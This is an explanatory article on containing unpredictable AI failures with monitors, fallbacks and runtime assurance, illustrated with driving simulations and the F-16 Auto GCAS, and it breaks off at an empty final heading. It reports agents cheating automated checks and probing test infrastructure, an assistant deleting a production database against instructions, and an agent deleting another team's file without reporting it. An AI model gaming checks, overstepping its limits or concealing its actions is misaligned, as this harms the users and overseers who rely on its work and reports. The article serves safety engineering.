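# Containing unpredictable AI failures with monitors, fallbacks, human oversight and limited deployment

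## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Safety engineering is the discipline of preventing accidents in systems whose parts sometimes fail. It was developed for aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants. Engineers now also apply it to systems that contain an AI model, such as a self-driving car, a program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, or an agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) with access to a company's database. These models sometimes fail in ways that their developers did not foresee and cannot explain afterwards. Developers can respond by training a better model or by adding safeguards, meaning anything outside the model that prevents, catches or limits its failures. A monitor watches the model's inputs, its outputs or the state of the system, and raises an alarm or triggers an intervention. A fallback is the simpler or more trusted behaviour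 that takes over when the system overrides the model. Human supervisors are also safeguards, as are limits on where a system operates and what it may do.

A model that fails less often than its predecessor may not make a system safer if it fails in stranger ways, because safeguards that caught nearly all of the old failures may miss many of the new ones. The question is whether safeguards can prevent harm from failures that nobody predicted.

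### Two models and a formula

Take two models with invented numbers. Model A fails on 1 task in 100. Its failures are of known kinds, engineers have built checks for those kinds, and the safeguards miss only 1 failure in 1,000. Model B fails on 1 task in 1,000, but nobody can say in advance what its failures will look like, and the safeguards miss 1 in 10. If every missed failure does harm, then

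harm rate = failure rate × miss rate

where the miss rate is the share of the model's failures that the safeguards do not stop in time. Over a million tasks the two systems compare as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures that the safeguards stop | 9,990 | 900 |
| Failures that cause harm | 10 | 100 |
| Harm rate | 1 task in 100,000 | 1 task in 10,000 |

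B is ten times safer than A on average when each runs alone, but with the safeguards in place, B's system does ten times as much harm as A's. B's system is safer only if its safeguards miss fewer than 1 in 100 failures, since 1/1,000 × 1/100 gives A's harm rate of 1 in 100,000. B's safeguards can miss up to ten times as large a share of failures as A's before B loses its advantage, because B fails a tenth as often.

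The formula gives every harm the same weight. If each of B's rare failures also did ten times as much damage, its safeguards would need a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 to break even.

It also leaves out the harm that safeguards do themselves. A monitor that stops a self-driving car for no reason may cause a collision from behind, which Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe as a frequent event in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. So the formula needs a second term:

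harm rate = (failure rate × miss rate) + (success rate × false alarm rate × chance that a needless intervention does harm)

The success rate is the share of tasks the model does correctly, and the false alarm rate is the share of those tasks that the monitor wrongly flags. Suppose A's monitor flags 1 correct task in 100 and 1 needless intervention in 1,000 does harm. That adds about 1 harm per 100,000 tasks, which doubles the total for A's system. Now suppose B's engineers, who do not know what to look for, tighten their monitor until it misses only 1 failure in 200 but flags 1 correct task in 20. Missed failures then cause harm on 1 task in 200,000, half the rate for A's system, but needless interventions cause harm on 1 task in 20,000. Overall, B's system is nearly three times as harmful as A's, even though its miss rate meets the 1-in-100 test.

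*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case of a monitor so restrictive that it gives a warning for every input. The neural network is then safe but performs badly. It is also safe only where stopping is harmless, as it is for a program that sorts photographs but not for a car on a motorway.

### Reliability and safety, failures and hazards

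Model B is the more reliable component, but the system that uses it is less safe. Engineers have long distinguished reliability from safety. Reliability is how consistently a component does what its designers require. Safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, and means that the system causes no accidents or acceptably few. Kästner's *Safety* (2024), a textbook chapter on software that contains machine learning, borrows an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thickening the walls of a tank of flammable gas makes the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. Adding a valve that releases gas above a set pressure can make the tank safer, even with thinner, less reliable walls.

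Accidents can happen even when every component is reliable. The parts may each work as specified but interact in a way nobody anticipated, the designers may have made a wrong assumption, or someone may operate the system outside the conditions it was built for. Kästner therefore classifies most of what AI developers call safety, including accuracy and robustness to small changes in the input, as reliability.

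The other distinction is between a failure and a hazard. A component fails when it stops doing what is required of it. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, whatever its cause. Kästner's example is a delivery robot driving too fast on a pavement without recognising pedestrians. The cause could be a wrong prediction by the pedestrian-detection model, a misjudgement of the right speed for the conditions, a bug in the speed controller or worn brakes. Often several mistakes combine, and investigators cannot clearly identify which one was responsible. The hazard is the same in every case, and it does not always lead to an accident, since the pavement may be empty.

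### Failures nobody expected and failures nobody can explain

The word "unpredictable" can mean that engineers did not anticipate a failure or that they cannot diagnose it afterwards. The two need to be distinguished because either can happen without the other.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of AI failures that were surprising at first but later explained. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had done well in testing because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was drawing on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney",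 behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers had evidently not expected anyone to hold one.

The Space Shuttle is the reverse case. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) report in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that nobody fully understood why and that every attempt to fix it had failed. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

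Before a system goes into service, engineers cannot write a check for a failure they do not anticipate. If they anticipate a failure but cannot diagnose it, they can still guard against it because they know what it looks like. But they cannot remove the cause, and they have trouble telling whether a repair has worked or the failure just has not come up again. Model B is hard to protect mainly because engineers do not anticipate its failures. Large language models may well have both problems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, attribute the faults that remain in these models after training to huge numbers of individually rare defects. A list of known failure modes (the particular ways a component goes wrong) would not cover such defects, and finding the cause of one would do little about the rest.

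### Guarding against the hazard instead of the cause

The case for containing such failures starts from the fact that many different failures lead to the same few hazards. A safeguard that detects the hazard can therefore work without anyone knowing which failure produced it, or why. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a ship's designer, who can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. Similarly, they describe how air traffic controllers keep ample distance between aircraft, which leaves time to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone.

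Engineers can apply this idea to AI by treating the model as a black box and trusting the parts around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that external guards can give strong assurance about a system while assuming little about the AI inside it. For example, a guard that detects an imminent collision in the last second may not need to know exactly what led to it. In one version of this approach, which aviation engineers call runtime assurance, a trusted monitor and fallback limit what an untrusted controller can do.

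In the formula, the containment claim is that B's miss rate need not be much higher than A's. If the safeguards check only for hazards, they should catch a hazard about as often whether or not the failure behind it is familiar.

Terrosi and colleagues tested something close to this, and their result casts some doubt on the claim. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. They paired it with a conventional monitor that had its own LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by laser. The monitor had no access to the network's workings and braked when the car came too close to an obstacle, whatever the reason. The researchers first recorded 2,400 scenarios for each stage of training without the monitor. They then replayed each trip that ended in a crash, with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds. From this they calculated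 the monitor's coverage, which is the share of crashes it prevented, or one minus the miss rate.

The monitor's coverage, meaning the share of crashes it prevented, depended on which network was driving. In the traffic setting with twice the usual number of vehicles, the network from the second stage of training crashed 0.69 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the monitor prevented 75% of those crashes. The network from the fifth stage crashed 0.51 times per kilometre, 26% less often, but the monitor prevented only 60%. With the monitor on, the fifth-stage network therefore crashed 18% more often than the second-stage one (0.204 against 0.173 times per kilometre). It also crashed more often in the other three traffic settings, though the difference was very small in the default setting. Terrosi and colleagues explain that further training had taught the network to handle many of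 the situations in which the monitor could have prevented a crash, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor couldn't prevent. Anyone who assumed that the coverage measured on the earlier network still held for the later one would have underestimated the later network's crash rate with the monitor on by 39%.

So a safeguard that works whatever the cause of a failure can still depend on the model it guards, because the model's failures determine which hazards arise and how much time they leave. The study has obvious limits, since its cars crashed every few kilometres and its authors offer the numbers as proof that the effect exists, without suggesting that it is typical. All five versions of the car were safer with the monitor than without it, and the fifth was much safer than the first. The later network's failures were harder to stop, but that does not mean they were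 harder to predict. The experiment shows that a safeguard's miss rate measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for the next.

### Two views of unpredictable failure

Some engineers and computer scientists treat a model as an unreliable component and think the system around it can still be safe. Kästner doubts that a model's mistakes will become rare enough for developers to ignore, at least where an accident could do serious harm, and so advises them to assume mistakes and design for them. Kästner's chapter recommends letting users undo actions, detecting mistakes independently, and isolating components so that one mistake does not spread. It also suggests feeding wrong predictions into a running system to make sure its builders have planned for mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby go further in their 2025 paper, calling the alignment of opaque models (training them to behave as intended)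 an intractable problem and urging engineers to "start engineering systems that Use AI Safely".

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position because they are dissatisfied with two common proposals. The first, alignment, leaves safety decisions to the model. The second, having a person approve every action, gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without really checking them or the product loses to a less careful competitor. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes options between these two: monitoring, circuit breakers that halt operations when some quantity crosses a threshold, fail-safes that return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and the security rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

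None of these authors thinks the approach is complete. Kästner warns that no method of hazard analysis guarantees a full list of hazards, and safeguards designed for the listed hazards may not protect against one that was missed. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic because they assume AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI assistance. They also acknowledge that competition might push companies to deploy AI without adequate control, or that one company's agent might run on almost every consumer device, where a single fault could cause an enormous loss of data. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), on AI guardrails, suggests that "guardrail" may be too simple a concept and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways of controlling risk. Dulac and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, rank protection systems and redundancy (duplicate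 components) among the least effective and most expensive ways to make anything safe. They prefer to remove the hazard or loosen the connections through which problems spread.

The opposing view is that a safe design requires predictable failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They prefer systems that fail in expected ways to systems that fail rarely but unpredictably. One reason is that two agents can have the same accuracy while one always fails on the same few tasks and the other fails at random, and users can keep only the first away from the tasks it gets wrong. Aviation and nuclear engineers model failure modes explicitly, thousands of them for reactors, and often have a system enter a safe mode when its uncertainty passes a threshold. Similarly,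 if an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, users can check its work or take over when its confidence is low.

That preference is too strong as a general rule. The two-model example supports it while B's miss rate is above 1 in 100 and contradicts it below that. But Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly than the word suggests, to mean whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. An agent could do that without anyone understanding why it fails, and its warnings would lower the miss rate even for failures that nobody had catalogued.

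Some researchers belong to both camps. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote both the essay and the reliability study. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to treat the model as an untrusted black box, but they also insist that testing is not enough and that engineers need to know how a system works and how it fails. These positions are compatible if engineers understand the overall system, including the checks placed around the model, even though nobody understands the model itself.

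How far that is possible depends on the application. An instrument can measure a car's distance from an obstacle, and the rule for acting on that distance is short. There are few such quantities to measure when a language model writes software or answers research questions. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness in such uses is hard to specify and check, and that the checker will probably be another AI model. A monitor then has to assess the output itself, and it is likely to work best on the kinds of mistake its designers already know. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers of the most capable general-purpose models have so far made only limited use of established safety engineering, and that some of the developers' own practices may undermine it. Much of the evidence on whether containment works therefore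 comes from aircraft, reactors and cars, where engineers could usually identify the dangerous physical states in advance.

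## How unpredictable the failures of current models are

A model's failures can be hard to predict for three reasons, and different safeguards work for each. Random failures happen on one run of a task but not on the next, even with the same input. Systematic failures happen every time on certain inputs but go undiscovered until someone tries one. Triggered failures appear when something around the model changes, such as its instructions, its tools or the other agents it works with.

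### Which safeguards work against each kind

Repeated sampling, or running a task several times and taking the most common answer, works only against random failures. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gets each one wrong on 1 run in 10. If the runs fail independently, a majority vote over three runs is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Another model might also have a 10% error rate but always get the same tenth of the questions wrong. Voting would leave its error rate at 10%, because all three runs would give the same wrong answer to those questions.

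Engineers can find more systematic failures by testing a wider range of inputs, and can then avoid using the model on inputs it gets wrong. To catch failures that testing does not find, they need a check that works differently from the model, such as a rule about the physical state of the system. A second AI model may also help, but only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

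Even a large test can miss triggered failures, because it may not include the trigger. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how often agents cheated on a task to pass an automated check, in 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tested such agents one at a time could measure a low rate of cheating and then see a much higher one in deployment. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, so a monitor would probably have to both block the cheat and hide it from other agents.

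Engineers can limit the conditions in which a model operates, watch for changes in those conditions, and test again after a change. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test results may no longer hold after a developer changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the workflow, so someone should document each change and retest the parts it affects. This helps less with changes that nobody announces, such as a new layout on a website the model reads.

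It is often unclear from a single incident which kind of failure caused it. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database despite being instructed not to. To find out whether that failure was random, someone would have to recreate the conditions and run the assistant many times.

### How consistent agents are from run to run

Rabanser and colleagues ran this kind of repeated test on two benchmarks, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contain errors such as wrong answer keys.

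They gave each agent every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose. From the results they calculated twelve metrics: four for consistency, three for robustness to those changes, three for predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and two for safety. The most direct measure of random failure is outcome consistency:

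outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs on which the agent completed the task. A task that the agent always completes scores 1, and so does a task that it always fails. A task that it completes on four runs out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04, so even one deviation costs a lot.

A model can also score well on this metric by failing consistently. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives this small 2024 Anthropic model an accuracy of only 20.5% on τ-bench but an outcome consistency of 0.76. Its failures are fairly easy to plan around, but they are frequent.

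Rabanser and colleagues found only modest outcome consistency in all the models, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Where they could, the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers, so an operator can't remove it just by changing a setting.

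In the robustness tests, most models coped well when tools failed or data formats changed, but, oddly, many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A failure that depends on wording may be systematic and still look random to a company whose customers phrase their requests differently. Repeating the same request would not fix it, but rewording the request and comparing the answers might.

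The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Part of this gap comes from how the score is calculated. Claude 3 Haiku fails four in five τ-bench tasks but still scores 0.70, because repeated failure on the same task counts as consistent and robustness compares an agent only with its own normal accuracy. A score that starts at 0.70 has less room to rise than an accuracy that starts at 20%. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the study, lists reliability scores of 0.79 and 0.89 on two sets of tasks, with accuracies of 62.8% and 79.5%. The modest outcome consistency of strong models is better evidence that random failures persist, because it does not depend on the overall score.

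Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the researchers tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. Other scaffolds might give quite different results.

### Whether longer tasks fail more randomly

Another way to measure the random part is to split a model's error in two. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard decomposition from statistics:

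error = bias² + variance

A model's bias is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and its variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no pattern across runs.

Suppose a model writes a program that should pass ten tests, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A steady model fails the same test on every run, while an erratic model fails each test at random on 1 run in 10.

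| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Error incoherence | 0 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues score coding tasks in this way, and for multiple-choice questions they use a related formula based on probabilities. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The work dates from the summer of 2025, so these models are now old.

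Across these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty might explain this, since models reason longer on hard questions, so the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that this still does not isolate an effect of the model, because for many questions a long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is answering. The objection is fair, but it makes little difference to an engineer who only wants to know whether long runs fail in less repeatable ways. It matters more to a developer who hopes to make errors more consistent by shortening the reasoning.

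The results for model size are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family (up to 32 billion parameters), larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed flat or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. When the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimisation algorithm, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. RobertM points out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. A reply from the paper's side conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

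RobertM also objects to measuring incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. By that measure, a model with very little variance and even less bias counts as highly incoherent although it almost never errs, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. This objection does matter for containment, because an engineer deciding whether to add repeated sampling needs to know the size of the variance as well as its share. If a developer removes most of a model's systematic errors but leaves the random ones, the model's incoherence rises even though it has become safer.

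Hägele and colleagues also tested repeated sampling. They collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias did not change. They warn that averaging may be impractical for agents whose actions are irreversible. A system could still compare several proposed actions before carrying one out, but it would need extra runs at every step.

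### Whether a model's confidence reveals its errors

A monitor can use a model's confidence to decide which outputs to check only if that confidence drops when the model is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its own confidence after finishing a task. They sorted the tasks into groups by confidence and calculated

calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

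where the sum runs over the groups, n is the number of tasks in a group and N is the total. An agent that is 90% confident on every task but completes only 70% of them scores 0.8.

A monitor needs more than well-calibrated confidence scores. An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and completes 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a monitor identify the 20% it failed. The researchers also measured discrimination, which is how often an agent was more confident in a task it had completed than in one it had failed. Random confidence scores would give 0.5. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41 on τ-bench, so it tended to be slightly more confident in the tasks it failed.

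Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. The study's overall predictability score can obscure this difference. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on the tasks where its accuracy was 79.5%, but an agent with the same accuracy would have received that score by stating 79.5% confidence every time. On the other set of tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.80, where stating a constant confidence would have scored 0.77.

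A model's own uncertainty may also be a poor guide once it has made a mistake. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had open models from three families write long factual answers and used an AI checker with web search to label each claim as supported or not. On one set of questions, 63% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start of its answers, and this rate had risen by 14% in relative terms by the end. The largest Qwen3 model's rate started at 11% but had a relative rise of 153%.

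Chakrabarti finds that larger models' errors cluster more, and concludes that bigger models are less reliable. That conclusion is misleading if "reliable" means making fewer errors, because 75% of the largest model's claims were supported overall, against 37% of the smallest's. In Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the chance of a fabrication straight after a supported claim fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. Straight after a fabrication, the chance of another was about 80% in the smallest and 50% in the largest, relative increases of 8% and 71%.

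To explain the clusters, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger reference model. For each possible next token (a word or part of a word), let δ be the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the reference model's. Then, averaging over the tokens the model might choose,

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The model's own uncertainty, meaning how widely it spreads its probability over possible tokens, appears only in the first term on the right. The variance term depends on the reference model's predictions for each token, so no signal from the model alone can measure it directly. The variance term's share of the total grew from 31% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters to 49% in the one with 14 billion.

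The model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the reference model both jumped at the first fabrication in an answer. The uncertainty then halved within one token, while the disagreement took three to five tokens to halve. Chakrabarti's explanation is that once the text contains a false claim, it is easy to continue fluently from it. Semantic entropy, a common detector that samples several answers and checks whether their meanings differ, gave readings 28–34% lower on later fabrications than on the first one, but there were nearly four times as many later fabrications as first ones.

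This suggests that a monitor should treat the rest of an answer as suspect after the first warning, even if the model's confidence recovers. It also limits how much repeated sampling can help. A false claim may begin as a random choice, but every continuation sampled after it builds on the mistake, so the system has to resample from a point before the claim.

Chakrabarti reduced later fabrications by 35–74% by adjusting the model's choice of tokens, but this required running the stronger reference model alongside it, which limits the method's practical use. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and all the models ran with their reasoning mode off. Models that reason before answering may catch more of their own mistakes.

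### What averages hide

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would lose very little of its score. They treat safety as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere cannot offset, and calculate it as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

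Another AI model judges whether the agent broke a rule, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity or charge the right amount, and rates the severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule on 64% of τ-bench tasks with an average severity of 0.70, which gives a safety score of 0.55. The most recent models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation throughout.

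The separate score is still an average, so an agent that commits the most severe violation on 1 task in 100 gets the same 0.99 as one that commits the mildest on 4 tasks in 100. Princeton rounds the scores to two decimals, so GPT-5.5's score of 1.00 on one set of tasks is compatible with the most severe violation on 1 task in 250.

The same problem affects results for the newest models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

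The averages are useful for comparing models, and a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss, but they don't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon would score 8.0% if it cheated on 8% of runs in every scenario, or if it cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. An operator would need a monitor everywhere in the first case, but in the second could remove all the cheating that the test found by keeping the model away from two kinds of task. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could likewise mean that it cheats on one run in five in a single scenario. The average also doesn't distinguish a deleted file from a harmless shortcut.

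Rare random failures are also easy to miss within a scenario. According to Faisal, Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. An agent that cheats on 10% of runs of a variant has a 59% chance of not cheating in any of the five.

An average failure rate can also hide a change in the kind of failure. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more often. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so some of those four increases may be due to chance. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure. A safeguard that only blocked web searches would therefore have missed a larger share of the cheating with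 these instructions than without them.

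## Switching to a trusted fallback before a safety limit is crossed

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks how close the system is to a hazard, and a trusted fallback takes over from the untrusted controller before the system crosses a safety limit. The switch does not depend on what the controller is doing wrong, whereas a block on web searches stops only one way of cheating. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s.

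### How the Simplex architecture works

A Simplex system has an untrusted controller that does the useful work and a fallback controller that only has to keep the system safe. In a self-driving car, a neural network might steer and set the speed, with emergency braking as the fallback. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a loop that the system repeats at every time step:

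1. The untrusted controller proposes an action, such as holding the current speed.
2. The monitor reads the state of the system and calculates the state that this action would lead to.
3. The switching rule tests whether the fallback could still avoid the hazard from that next state.
4. If it could, the system carries out the proposed action. If it couldn't, the fallback takes over immediately.
5. Once a release condition holds, the untrusted controller gets control back.

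Suppose the system starts in a state from which the fallback can avoid the hazard. Every action that passes the test leads to another such state, and the fallback keeps the system in such states, so the system can always avoid the hazard. This is true however the untrusted controller chooses its actions, so engineers can leave that complicated controller unverified and verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which are fairly simple. They can also replace the controller without repeating the verification.

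If the untrusted controller gets control back as soon as the state is safe again, a persistent fault may push the system back towards the limit, and control will switch repeatedly between the two controllers. Designers can instead keep the fallback in control for a fixed time, until the system reaches a particular condition, or until a person has looked at the problem. When nobody can explain the failure, there is a good case for waiting for a person, because a safe state does not show that the fault has gone.

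Some systems adjust the proposed action instead of switching to a fallback. A car might ease off the accelerator as it nears the limit and brake only if that is not enough. This gives a smoother ride but requires more computation.

### The safety envelope

The switching rule relies on the safety envelope, which is the set of states from which the fallback can still avoid the hazard. This set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but which no controller can stop in time.

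For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the boundary of the envelope is the stopping distance:

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

The delay runs from the sensor reading to the moment the brakes take effect. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the vehicle travels 7.5 m during the delay and 22.5 m while braking, so the fallback needs 30 m. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, it needs 45 m. A more accurate monitor that takes a second longer therefore has to intervene 15 m earlier.

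Suppose the car is 32 m from the obstacle and the network's proposed action is to hold the car's speed for the next 0.2 seconds. That would bring the car to 29 m, which is outside the envelope, so the fallback brakes now and the car stops with 2 m to spare. A monitor that tested only the current distance would allow this action because 32 m is more than 30 m. The fallback would then brake at the next check, from 29 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s.

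The envelope is reliable only if the numbers used to calculate it are accurate. On a wet road that halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 52.5 m to stop, and a monitor that still uses 30 m will brake far too late. Designers can add a margin for such conditions, but the car will then brake needlessly more often on dry roads.

The standards organisation ASTM International includes this margin in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), which covers drones and other aircraft. Designers must set both the bounds that the system must never cross and an earlier threshold at which the fallback starts. They must also account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. They may use the system only in conditions where a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can deal with it, so extending the monitor to new conditions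 doesn't help until a fallback works there too.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies this design to a human pilot. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA developed it, and the US Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in late 2014. It is designed to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground.

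The system has a single recovery manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if that manoeuvre began now, using navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map. When that path would enter the safety buffer above the terrain, the system takes over. It hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. A steep dive at high altitude does not trigger it, because the jet still has plenty of room to pull up.

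Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the student could not respond. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

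Besides loss of consciousness, AFRL lists disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and overload among the causes that the system covers. A safeguard aimed at the causes would need a different detector for each and would miss any cause nobody had listed. Auto GCAS needs none of these detectors because the recovery path is the same whether the pilot is unconscious or looking the wrong way. ASTM draws the same parallel with AI by classing the pilot as an "unassured function", because even a licensed pilot may on rare occasions be unable to react.

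Needless interventions were a major concern. Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which could leave them without its protection in a later emergency.

To find out how long the system could wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An attentive pilot would already have pulled up by the time less than that remains, so an intervention then does not count as a nuisance. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a setting with smaller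 buffers for low flying.

Not interfering leaves gaps in protection. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 and 12, probably because the pages date from different times. AFRL says that the crashes the system is designed to prevent account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98% of them. These figures come from the developers, and counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. That judgement is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive.

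This record has persuaded other services. Naval Aviation News (2026) reports that Marine aviators pushed for a similar system on older F/A-18 Hornets after seeing Auto GCAS save F-16 pilots. The US Navy will also install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) notes that the Super Hornet already warns its pilot about terrain. A warning relies on the pilot to respond, however, and the pilot may be the one who has failed.

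Auto GCAS protects only against collisions with the ground. AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions, and preventing those requires a separate monitor and a data link between aircraft. Covering more hazards also makes the fallback harder to design, since a manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft must not cause a crash into the ground.

### Checking the fallback during operation

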